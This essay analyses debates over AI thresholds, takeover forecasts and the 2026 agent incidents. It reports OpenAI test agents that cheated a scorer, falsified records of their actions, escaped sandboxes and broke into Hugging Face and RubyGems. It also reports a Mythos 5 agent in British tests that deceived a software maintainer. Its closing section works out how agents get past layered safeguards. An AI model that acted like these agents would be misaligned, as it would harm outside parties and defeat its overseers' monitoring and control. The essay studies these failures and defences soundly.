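The AI Futures Project also expects AI to speed up AI research until institutions cannot react in time. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland, one of the main writers of *AI 2027*, says the scenario takes about a year to get from AI that can fully automate coding to superintelligence.

Institutions do respond in this story, but they have almost no time. Staff at the leading company notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research. China has stolen the company's model and is only a few months behind. A committee of company and government officials must vote on whether to keep racing or slow down. In the worse ending, the company keeps racing, and the AI systems align their successors with their own aims. In the better one, the company slows down and switches to a safer development method, with only a few months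 to check that it has worked. Lifland says the writers tried for a while to produce a good ending that did not depend on a few months being enough, but could not make the international politics believable.

That difficulty is some evidence of how narrow the writers think the path is. It is weaker evidence of how likely the story is, as Lifland readily grants. The writers included many details that they considered individually unlikely, and the lead author's median forecast had already moved later by publication.

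The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe would not necessarily delay this loop. An AI company can use its newest model on its own research without waiting for customers such as hospitals to approve it, and its staff are unusually good at using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt the loop because more research may not bring proportionally more progress. The number of papers on machine learning doubles in under two years, but researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas, and one design, the transformer, has dominated for most of a decade. The AI Futures Project accepts that this conformity could slow progress but does not expect it to be decisive. In 2025 the two sides argued mostly by analogy, but measurements of the speed of AI research can now inform the disagreement.

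In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought expects a burst of AI-driven progress to force decisions "on a timescale far shorter than what human institutions are designed for", with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error. Aligned superintelligence could help with some of the resulting problems, but others would arrive before it did. On this account, institutions could fall behind even if every AI did exactly what its operators wanted.

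### Irretrievability: a first failure with no second attempt

Safety engineers depend on learning from accidents. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that superintelligence would make this impossible. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. NASA's engineers understood every component well enough to trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon did so.

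Yudkowsky and Soares see no equivalent in AI. When a model behaves badly, its developer retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model went wrong. They compare AI companies to alchemists who watched colleagues go mad without knowing that mercury was the poison. Their complaint is that the companies survive small failures but learn too little from them. Better methods for examining models could address this.

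A failure that nobody survives is a separate problem. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky approaches it through projects that allowed no second attempt (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The builders of the Viking 1 lander planned to make later repairs by sending software updates from Earth. In 1982, an update meant for the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive the updates needed to fix the mistake. A company that plans to retrain or shut down a misbehaving agent should worry about the same thing, since the agent may damage the tools needed to do either.

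NASA lost the Mars Observer spacecraft three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked and built up during the eleven-month flight. Ground tests had not reproduced eleven months of leakage without gravity. Yudkowsky thinks tests of AI have a worse version of this defect. An AI can be tested safely only while it is unable to kill everyone, but what matters is how it would behave if it could, and an AI that reasons well will know the difference. A clever thief would repay a ten-dollar loan to be trusted with a billion, and an AI could similarly behave well in tests and still be dangerous once it was able to kill everyone.

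This shows that a gap between test and reality will remain, but not how wide it will be. A commenter under the essay objects that most of Yudkowsky's critics already accept that there will be a first critical attempt. They disagree about how much people can learn beforehand, which stories of lost spacecraft cannot settle. The objection is fair, since Mars Observer failed but many first missions have worked. According to a Lawfare review, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares leaves three matters unsettled: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

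### Each threshold without the others

Writers who fear all three thresholds tend to run them together, but a world could cross any one of them alone.

| Threshold crossed | What the world would look like | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion only | Agents often get past their restrictions, but they improve slowly and do local damage | Investigation, repair and new laws, as with human hackers |
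| Pace only | Agents obey their operators, but new weapons and new concentrations of power appear faster than governments can respond | Each operator's control over its own agents |
| Irretrievability only | AI improves over decades and no agent plots against anybody, but people hand essential systems to it, and a shared fault then wrecks them beyond repair | Monitoring and slow deliberation, until the first serious failure |

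The Mars Observer's failure was irretrievable even though the spacecraft had no intentions, so irretrievability does not require an adversary. Yudkowsky and Soares combine irretrievability with evasion, arguing that an AI able to kill everyone would not make the clumsy mistakes that would let people shut it down in time. If they are wrong about evasion, their prediction of extinction becomes much less convincing, but their warning that there may be no second attempt still applies.

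Because these concerns are separate, evidence about one does little to settle the others. If a company contained its agents for years, that would answer much of the worry about evasion but hardly any of Forethought's worry about institutions. An agent's escape from a badly built test environment is little reason to think that AI research is about to accelerate or that the damage will be permanent.

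### Paul Christiano's warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano combined all three concerns in a forecast with a time frame. Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the now standard method of training models on people's ratings of their answers, and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as saying at the opening of the Toronto lectures that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

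He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems with their own goals would make the important decisions on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone trying to stop them, including the American president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought many people would probably die. He put the chance of a takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible, and he hoped governments would slow development.

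A week later, Christiano estimated the risk for the next twelve months in a podcast interview, speaking as a private citizen (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He called it "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that would slow them down. This is consistent with his three-year estimate of a coin flip. A constant risk of 10% a year would add up to only about 27% over three years, but the coin flip assumes development at full speed, and Christiano places much of the danger after the first year.

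He gives about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if nobody slows down, and he thinks it quite likely that people would lose control during such a rapid advance. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises a scenario in which a swarm of agents inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself out. Billions of copies then take over internet-dependent infrastructure and overthrow the government. On why agents would want this, Field reports the concern that training rewards high scores, not real help, and that models are learning to game the scoring.

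Christiano thinks weak security makes matters worse because a company that paused could lose its models or methods to a rival that did not. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months and possibly up to a year. Christiano acknowledged that few people share that position.

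These percentages are Christiano's own judgement, not results from a model that others could check. A critic can reject the one-in-three figure and still accept that superintelligence would be hard to control if it came. But Christiano is unusually well placed to judge, and he asks for time and better safeguards, which Kapoor and Narayanan could support in part, rather than predicting that control is hopeless. The AI Futures Project wants far more time, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports its proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040.

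### Why smooth growth can still cross a threshold

Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to take a gradually larger part in AI research, without "a singular, discontinuous moment" when self-improvement begins. The AI Futures Project answers that its own forecasts contain no discontinuities either. It argues that exponential growth is continuous but can still be dangerous, just as the face of Mount Everest is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

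Even when capability grows smoothly, it can outpace institutions if it grows fast enough. Suppose that capability, on some agreed measure, doubles every *d* months, and that a government needs *r* months to notice a problem, agree on a remedy and put it into effect. By then capability has grown by a factor of 2^(*r*/*d*). If the response takes two years and capability doubles every year, agents are four times as capable when the remedy arrives, and a rule written for the old agents has a reasonable chance of working. If capability doubles every three months, they are 256 times as capable, and the rule has very little chance of working.

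Yudkowsky illustrates the point about irretrievability with the fall of France in 1940. French planners expected a German army to need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give France time to move troops. The Germans got through too quickly for that. Although their battalions crossed the border one after another, France could not study the first and rebuild its fortifications before the next arrived.

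The threshold argument does not depend on capabilities growing fast. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published in May 2026, argues that a transformation can be slow and still differ in kind from earlier ones. A monitor that catches every agent below some level of skill will fail when agents reach that level, whether that takes six months or twenty years. Slow growth would give people more time to build a better monitor, provided they could tell that the old one was about to fail.

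The continuity hypothesis is a claim about visible failures, not capability. Capability can rise smoothly while deceptive alignment keeps misbehaviour hidden. Yudkowsky and Soares draw an analogy with evolution, in which primates a tenth of the way to being hominids did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. They think an AI may show nothing unmistakably alarming while it is still too weak to be dangerous. They also doubt that people would act on a warning, since governments did not ban the riskiest research on viruses after the COVID-19 pandemic, even though nobody could rule out a laboratory leak.

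The threshold camp is less uniform than this suggests. Scott Alexander, who helped write the AI Futures Project's reply, defines a "point of no return" after which people could no longer plausibly stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he gives a 50% chance that an AI disaster or near-disaster will frighten the public before that point, as much as the September 11 attacks or the first weeks of COVID-19 did. He reasons that current systems fail erratically, and that an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon might act despite poor odds of success. But organisations may be slow to give AI control of dangerous systems, in which case early failures would look like ordinary bugs, and a superintelligence in a laboratory might be smart enough to wait. On Alexander's estimate, Narayanan's plan to learn from small failures could work in half of these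 futures. Yudkowsky and Soares would give it a lower chance, and a safety engineer would require a much higher one.

### The dispute over "speculative" risk

Governments have to decide how much weight to give a threshold that may lie ahead but that nobody can show is there. To answer this, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of uncertainty in *AI as Normal Technology*. Their example of the first is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The 2% reflected what astronomers did not yet know about the asteroid's course, and further measurements settled the matter. By contrast, when an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war over the next decade at 10%, the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

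By their definition, a risk is speculative if further research could show that the true risk is zero. The asteroid YR4 was therefore a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. They also classify catastrophic misalignment as speculative, because the argument for it depends on assumptions about AI systems that researchers can investigate.

They also reject the practice of multiplying the probability of an AI catastrophe by the harm it would cause and basing decisions on the result. Insurers can price car insurance because they have records of many similar accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a record of similar events nor an exact model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

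The AI Futures Project reads this as advice to pay such risks little attention, though it admits that Narayanan and Kapoor do not explicitly say so. It replies that the distinction is incoherent, because forecasters also disagree about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 were below 16% and another quarter were above 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed by a factor of ten on the yearly risk of dying in one. Unknown facts could decide the outcome in both cases, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon or whether future AI will behave like an agent. Someone with complete foreknowledge would put the probability of either catastrophe at 0% or 100%.

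The appeal to a god proves too much, since a god would also know how every die will land, yet people still usefully distinguish the chance in a fair die from their ignorance of what a sealed envelope contains. The evidence about forecasters is better because it shows that most real risks mix both kinds of uncertainty. The AI Futures Project itself concludes that AI differs from nuclear war more in degree than in kind. The distinction is therefore blurred rather than incoherent, but that is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to sort risks into two categories. Narayanan and Kapoor also apply the distinction inconsistently. They treat the erosion of social trust by AI as a real concern, although nobody knows whether AI will erode trust or improve it.

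*AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts the distinction and disputes only which side of it AI falls on. Researchers settled the question about the asteroid by measuring a single path more precisely. The danger from AI is more like that of nuclear war, because it depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI, on deliberate misuse and on behaviour that emerges later. That seems right for AI risk as a whole, but less clearly so for the narrower question of whether a given training method produces agents that hide their aims, because researchers can study that in a laboratory.

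The AI Futures Project also objects that even a sound distinction would not justify waiting. Its example is a column by the economist Tyler Cowen from 3 March 2020. Cowen described "growthers", who extrapolated the spread of the new coronavirus and foresaw a pandemic, and "base-raters", who distrusted such models and noted that the world usually changes slowly. People who demanded proof that the virus would spread everywhere got it too late to be useful, and would have done better to act on the best available guess. One complaint is that COVID-19 is a convenient example, and that the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910 came to nothing. The AI Futures Project answers that people should weigh the odds and costs rather than believe every alarm, and should not treat deep uncertainty as proof of safety.

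COVID-19 is a strong example against inaction but a weaker guide to AI. By the day of Cowen's column, Italy, Iran and South Korea already had serious outbreaks, and the harm itself was growing. In AI, capability is visibly growing, and the two sides dispute whether that growth will lead to catastrophe.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best reply is to drop their division of risks into two categories and keep their policy, which never required ignoring speculative risks. They can say that when research might resolve an uncertainty, the right response is to do the research, as astronomers did with YR4, while building defences that are useful whether or not the danger is real. They can add that the more a measure restricts liberty, the stronger the evidence for it should be, since in their view a democratic state should not restrict people on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people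 can reject. In the case of COVID-19, that would have meant stockpiling masks and developing tests on weak evidence, but asking for stronger evidence before closing schools. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, is already close to this position. It sets out the drawbacks of extraordinary government measures and proposes ways to build resilience without them.

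This reply answers the charge of complacency and shows how Narayanan and Kapoor differ from Cowen's base-raters. Its weakness is timing. Astronomers could wait for better measurements of YR4 because the possible impact was seven years away and observing an asteroid does not bring it closer. With AI, the companies that would supply the measurements are also building the more capable systems, and if Yudkowsky is right about irretrievability, the observation that settles the question could be the disaster itself. Resilience does not cover that case, because a society cannot recover if nobody is left able to repair it. Putting research first is therefore sound only if the research can finish before agents cross the threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor are confident that it can because they forecast slow change, which is the part of their view that the AI Futures Project rejects most firmly.

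## The agent incidents of 2026 and three readings of them

In 2026, agents being trained or tested broke into outside computers, wrote to websites they were only supposed to read, and tried to deceive real people. Nobody had told them to do any of this. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets.

### The test OpenAI was running

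OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified flaw and asks it to break in through that flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company left out many of the safeguards that protect its public products because it wanted to measure everything the models could do. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and OpenAI did not intend the agents to reach the internet or talk to one another, but it let them install software from a shared internal package store.

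The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Many of these were probably impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the intended flaw. The agents still rarely gave up. About 95% of those in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and collaboration, among other things. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with more safeguards.

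### How cheating became a break-in

OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July. The next day, an agent that had judged its task impossible found that it could leave messages for other agents in the package store, and it asked them for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

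According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, the agents took less than four hours to find a way to cheat by producing the correct flag for any task. But agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check. The agents could have received full marks by submitting their flags, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

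The agents spent most of their effort trying to deceive a scorer that did not exist. One agent with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack with easier ones, and others worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. A few gave up their own chances of passing to run experiments for the rest. Another group looked for information about the scorer on Hugging Face. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet and shared them. The next day agents used these and previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software to get into the company's live systems. METR counted 533 agents active on the message board at the time, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. About 700 took part in all.

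Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. Many of them had already stopped running at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators could not find out why. It is therefore unclear how much further the attack would have gone if those agents had kept running.

### What the agents damaged

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level control of one cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. They also reached five customer datasets that appeared related to the test. Dubach (2026) adds in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped. Hugging Face also found that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed (Fortune, 2026).

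In smaller intrusions, agents took over an application that a customer was running on the cloud platform Modal and used someone's account at another, unnamed organisation to store files. Between 13 and 19 July they turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator control of a research cluster. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products, but it had to rebuild the cluster and stop using the research model. This was a loss-of-control incident. On Apollo Research's scale it would count as a "deviation", the mildest degree, because the harm was far below a national emergency.

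### The signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening (Fortune, 2026). On 19 July, an alert about its own network led staff to the agents' activity. The next day, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Its staff had missed several earlier chances to discover the problem.

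| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an earlier message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
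| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the package store | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff learned that Hugging Face had reported a break-in | They contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected |

The alert on 27 June is the most damaging of these. By then, responders had connected the message board, the test and the suspicious activity, more than a week before the outage and two weeks before the break-in. Better detection would not have helped much at that point, because the company had already detected the problem and let it continue.

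### Agents on public websites

In early September, four outside researchers reported that agents had also been using public wikis as message boards. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, describes agents that spent weeks exchanging messages while they were supposed to be doing web research. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, reports 18,000 posts, most of them on an obscure German wiki. OpenAI had allowed the agents to read the internet but not to write to it. The agents asked each other for answers and shared what they found.

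OpenAI acknowledged the German wiki episode and called it an instance of misalignment, but Fortune (2026) notes that the company did not say when it had learned of the episode. It is less certain how widespread the behaviour was. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who say they have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class. Most of these finds consist of a handful of posts, and the volunteers have not linked most of the new sites to any company.

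A week later, three of the same researchers connected OpenAI's agents to an attack on RubyGems, a public repository of packages for the Ruby programming language. RubyGems had stopped accepting new accounts in May while its staff dealt with a flood of suspicious packages. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there were about 2,000 of them. The researchers say the agents also tried to steal API keys, the passwords that programs use to identify themselves.

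The evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems is circumstantial but fairly strong. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, notes that many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and that a language model appeared to have written the code. The packages also fetched the same kinds of files as the wiki agents and used similar tricks, and Willison finds this similarity the most convincing evidence. Many of the packages collected public documents from British government websites, presumably for a research task. It is unclear whether the agents obtained any keys.

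OpenAI replied that the agents' tasks were benign. That does not excuse the attack, since gathering public documents does not require attacking a software repository. Kovacs (2026) reported in mid-September, in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, that the company was looking into the matter. Willison complains about disclosure. If the researchers are right that OpenAI had not told RubyGems about the attack, the company either could not find it in its own logs or found it and kept quiet.

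The RubyGems attack also complicates Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that small, visible failures will give people time to prepare. RubyGems reported it on 12 May, the same day that an OpenAI agent left its first note for other agents inside the company. The damage was visible at once, but the public did not learn the apparent cause for four months, and the Hugging Face break-in took place in that time.

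### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of failure. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the agents did not escape from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 attempts by seven models at a cybersecurity challenge. In ten of these attempts, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

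Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort, which Field recounted from the Toronto lectures. An agent running on Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. It also left instructions for other agents, and later agents found and used its accounts.

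The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The behaviour started on 25 July, and AISI's staff shut everything down within an hour of discovering it on 28 July. A general security monitor caught it, because nobody had set one up for the test itself. AISI admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

Faulty instructions made some runs look impossible to solve within the rules. That cannot be the whole explanation, because agents also broke the rules in runs where they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI also doesn't know how far the agent believed it was dealing with real people. An agent that thought the maintainer was part of a simulation would be less deceitful than it looks, though just as dangerous to the maintainer.

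### How much the investigators could see

METR sent two of its own staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. One of them, Ajeya Cotra, had earlier debated the continuity hypothesis with Narayanan. They had unusually good access and read agents' private reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and had the right to remove non-public information, although METR says it noted any removal that mattered to its conclusions.

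There was too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several errors by these agents and noticed that the agents tended to adopt the point of view of whatever agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out deliberate deception. The broad facts are still reliable because OpenAI's records match Hugging Face's, but findings that agents rarely did something are less reliable.

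METR did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The main evidence on the first two questions comes from OpenAI itself. The readings of the incident disagree mostly about matters METR did not examine.

### Missing precautions

Many security practitioners see the incidents as an old-fashioned lapse. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American in *AI agents went rogue again* that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. OpenAI's agents found a way out of their sandboxes, Anthropic and Meta had connected tests to the internet by accident, and AISI had done so on purpose. Martin saw a lack of monitoring in all of them: "You just don't test without monitoring."

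OpenAI's findings are the best evidence for this reading. The company was already using monitors that read an agent's reasoning as it works on many of its training runs, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. The attack did not surprise security specialists either. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario "the industry has been forecasting".

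The estimate probably overstates how well the monitors would have worked. OpenAI says that during its investigation it used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. A monitor running in early July would not have had those improvements. An alert also might not have stopped the run, because OpenAI staff had let an earlier run continue after one. OpenAI has since changed that procedure, and staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now either show within 30 minutes that it is false or pause the activity.

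This reading does not explain the repairs of early July as well. Staff took the system offline, revoked credentials and closed the known routes, which is much of what a security manual recommends after a break-in. Those steps might have kept a human intruder out for weeks. OpenAI then restarted the tests, and agents had found new routes by the following day. Restarting the tests without understanding what had happened can still be called a basic mistake. But the mistake was to treat the problem as a set of security holes to close, when the agents had learned to look for more.

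### An alignment failure that will get worse

Many AI safety researchers focus on why the agents tried to break in at all. Kapoor and Narayanan attribute this reading to the safety community in general, linking to posts by Redwood Research and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. They say the community also predicts that agents will learn to reason covertly, which will make alignment harder, and that incidents will become more common and more damaging as capability grows.

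The diagnosis has strong support. The agents understood their instructions. One reasoned that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered telling a human what was going on, but none did. A few agents refused to take part. Others applied their scruples strangely. When one agent proposed sending a polite email to the owner of a dataset, another vetoed the idea as unethical, although the agents were already working from a computer they had hacked.

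Training seems to have encouraged the behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that complex forms of cheating and unauthorised communication between agents had both become more common as the run went on. Training had reinforced the cheating. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told Scientific American that developers stand to gain billions of dollars by eliminating this behaviour but still have not managed to do so.

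The prediction is harder to support. A rise during one training run shows that a particular way of training produced more cheating, which developers may be able to correct. It doesn't show that each generation of models will be worse than the last. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also apparently made no effort to disguise their reasoning. They went to great lengths to falsify records of their actions, and at least 7% of the transcripts contain small falsifications, but they did this to fool an automatic scorer. METR found only rare and weak signs of an intention to deceive humans. The Mythos 5 agent in the British test, however, worked hard to deceive a person.

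That openness matters to both readings. OpenAI now requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol is trained or tested with tools. This precaution would most likely have prevented the attack in July, but if agents learn to reason covertly, as the pessimists expect, it will be of little use against a later one.

### A security failure in an unfinished field

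Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position: known methods would have prevented the attack, but controlling later agents still needs a lot of research. In light of the incidents, they also write that they had underplayed "jaggedness", the unevenness of AI's abilities across different kinds of work, and had therefore underestimated how quickly agents could improve at skills such as hacking. This concession matters because their original argument relied on slow progress through the economy as a whole, and an agent that is mediocre at most jobs can still be very good at breaking into computers.

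AISI provides some of the best evidence for their position. It studies dangerous capabilities and has a competent security team, so carelessness is a less convincing explanation there than at OpenAI. AISI says it had once judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk and did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved. Even experts in the subject were late to notice that a precaution had become inadequate. AISI's remedies are familiar, though: tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that a task can be solved.

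The weak point is the claim that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. The claim is plausible, but it rests largely on OpenAI's tests of its own safeguards, which have the hindsight problem already described. Even a hundredfold reduction in agents' tendency to attack may not be enough for a company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once. A single agent found the Hugging Face credentials, and hundreds of others could then use them.

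The three readings are more compatible than their supporters sometimes suggest. The attack required both agents that would go beyond their task and a company that was not watching them, so fixing either problem would probably have prevented it. The remaining disagreement is about which fix will keep working as agents improve, and events at one level of capability can't settle that.

### "Rogue", "swarm" and "civilization"

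Commentators also disputed the wording of the first reports. Reuters published *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* (2026) on the day of OpenAI's disclosure, and many later headlines also used "rogue". Archer and Suhendra objected to the word in the title of their essay. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that it can obscure the human decisions that made such incidents possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she said. People built these agents to find security flaws and put them in faulty or deliberately permissive environments.

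The objection is right about responsibility. OpenAI chose the tasks, left the monitors off and restarted the tests. Its statement that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed" is true, but could easily lead readers to think that no human was at fault. OpenAI also calls the incident a "warning shot" for the world, which may be fair as a comment on what agents can now do, but makes one company's failure sound like everybody's problem.

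Mitchell's line leaves out too much of what the agents did. OpenAI asked them to hack a particular program in a particular way, and one agent noted in its reasoning that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. If you hire a locksmith to open your front door and he then breaks into the neighbour's house to look for tips, he has not simply done what you asked. The word "rogue" captures that, but it also suggests rebellion or a settled purpose of the agents' own, and the transcripts mostly show agents trying to pass a test.

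Words for the group cause similar trouble. The agents introduced "swarm" and "collective", and OpenAI and METR both repeat them. Some commentary even uses "civilization". Such language has some basis, since the agents divided up their work, developed conventions for vetoing each other's plans, and passed on their notes when their runs were about to end. One persuaded itself to give up its own chances because the information would help many others.

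But the message board was also disorganised. Agents raised false alarms and had to apologise for them, made confident predictions that were wrong, and got in the way of each other's attacks. The main board lasted less than two weeks, and its members spent most of their effort on a check that OpenAI had never switched on. METR warns that the agents it used for analysis may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the activity was. The word "civilization" does not help anyone prevent another attack, and it encourages people to ask what the agents wanted before asking what OpenAI did. It is more accurate to say that OpenAI's agents knowingly exceeded their task and broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI's monitors were off.

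## Whether ordinary safeguards hold against an agent that works around them

Important safeguards were switched off or missing during most of the 2026 incidents, so those incidents are a poor guide to how well a full set of safeguards would work against a stronger agent. A calculation with invented numbers is more useful here because it separates the problems that extra safeguards would solve from the ones they wouldn't.

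### The arithmetic of defence in depth

Suppose four safeguards check the repair agent's work: automated tests, a program that reviews each change, a monitor that reads the agent's commands, and an engineer who approves the result. Each misses one harmful change in ten. If the misses are independent, all four miss a harmful change with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. These figures are illustrative, and real ones could be much better or worse.

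A 1% chance of a common-cause failure would raise the chance that a harmful change gets through to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1%, which is roughly 100 times higher than before. Such a failure could happen, for example, if all four safeguards relied on the same record of what the agent changed and the agent could edit that record.

One per cent is a plausible assumption. Reliability engineers commonly assume that between 1% and 10% of an industrial component's failures have a cause that would also disable its backups. If each safeguard misses a tenth of cases, and a tenth of those misses are shared, the shared misses alone come to 1% of cases. Two reviewers that run on the same language model could easily share more than a tenth of their misses.

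Repeated attempts can also defeat safeguards that share no weakness. If an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past them on each independent try, the probability that it succeeds at least once in 10,000 tries is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%. A company that launches tens of thousands of agents at once could see that many tries in one test run.

That 63% holds only if the agent learns nothing from each try. A lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks at the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 turns. Similarly, an agent that can tell which safeguard stopped it can work on that one until it gets past, then move to the next. It needs an average of ten tries per safeguard, or 40 in total, instead of 10,000. Agents that leave notes for one another get the same advantage, because each can start where the last one stopped.

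| Situation | With four safeguards | With a fifth of the same quality |
|---|---|---|
| One try, independent safeguards | 1 in 10,000 gets through | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 independent tries | 63% chance of at least one success | About 10% |
| One try, with a 1% chance of common-cause failure | About 1% gets through | About 1% |
| An agent that learns which safeguard stopped it | About 40 tries on average | About 50 tries |

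More attempts by an agent are a problem of scale. If their number grows tenfold, one more independent safeguard can restore the original odds. A weakness shared by the safeguards, or an agent that learns from being blocked, breaks the assumptions behind that calculation, and adding another safeguard of the same sort then does very little. Engineers can instead build safeguards that work in different ways and avoid telling the agent which one blocked it. The threshold view therefore needs the stronger claim that capable agents will find shared weaknesses faster than people can remove them.

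The calculation also leaves out the defender's best opportunity, which is to act on the early blocked attempts. The safeguards block thousands of harmful attempts before one succeeds, so a company that stopped all its agents after the first few would rarely see the ten-thousandth. But harmful attempts are hard to recognise because agents also run into restrictions all day by mistake, and an operator who halted everything each time would get no work done.

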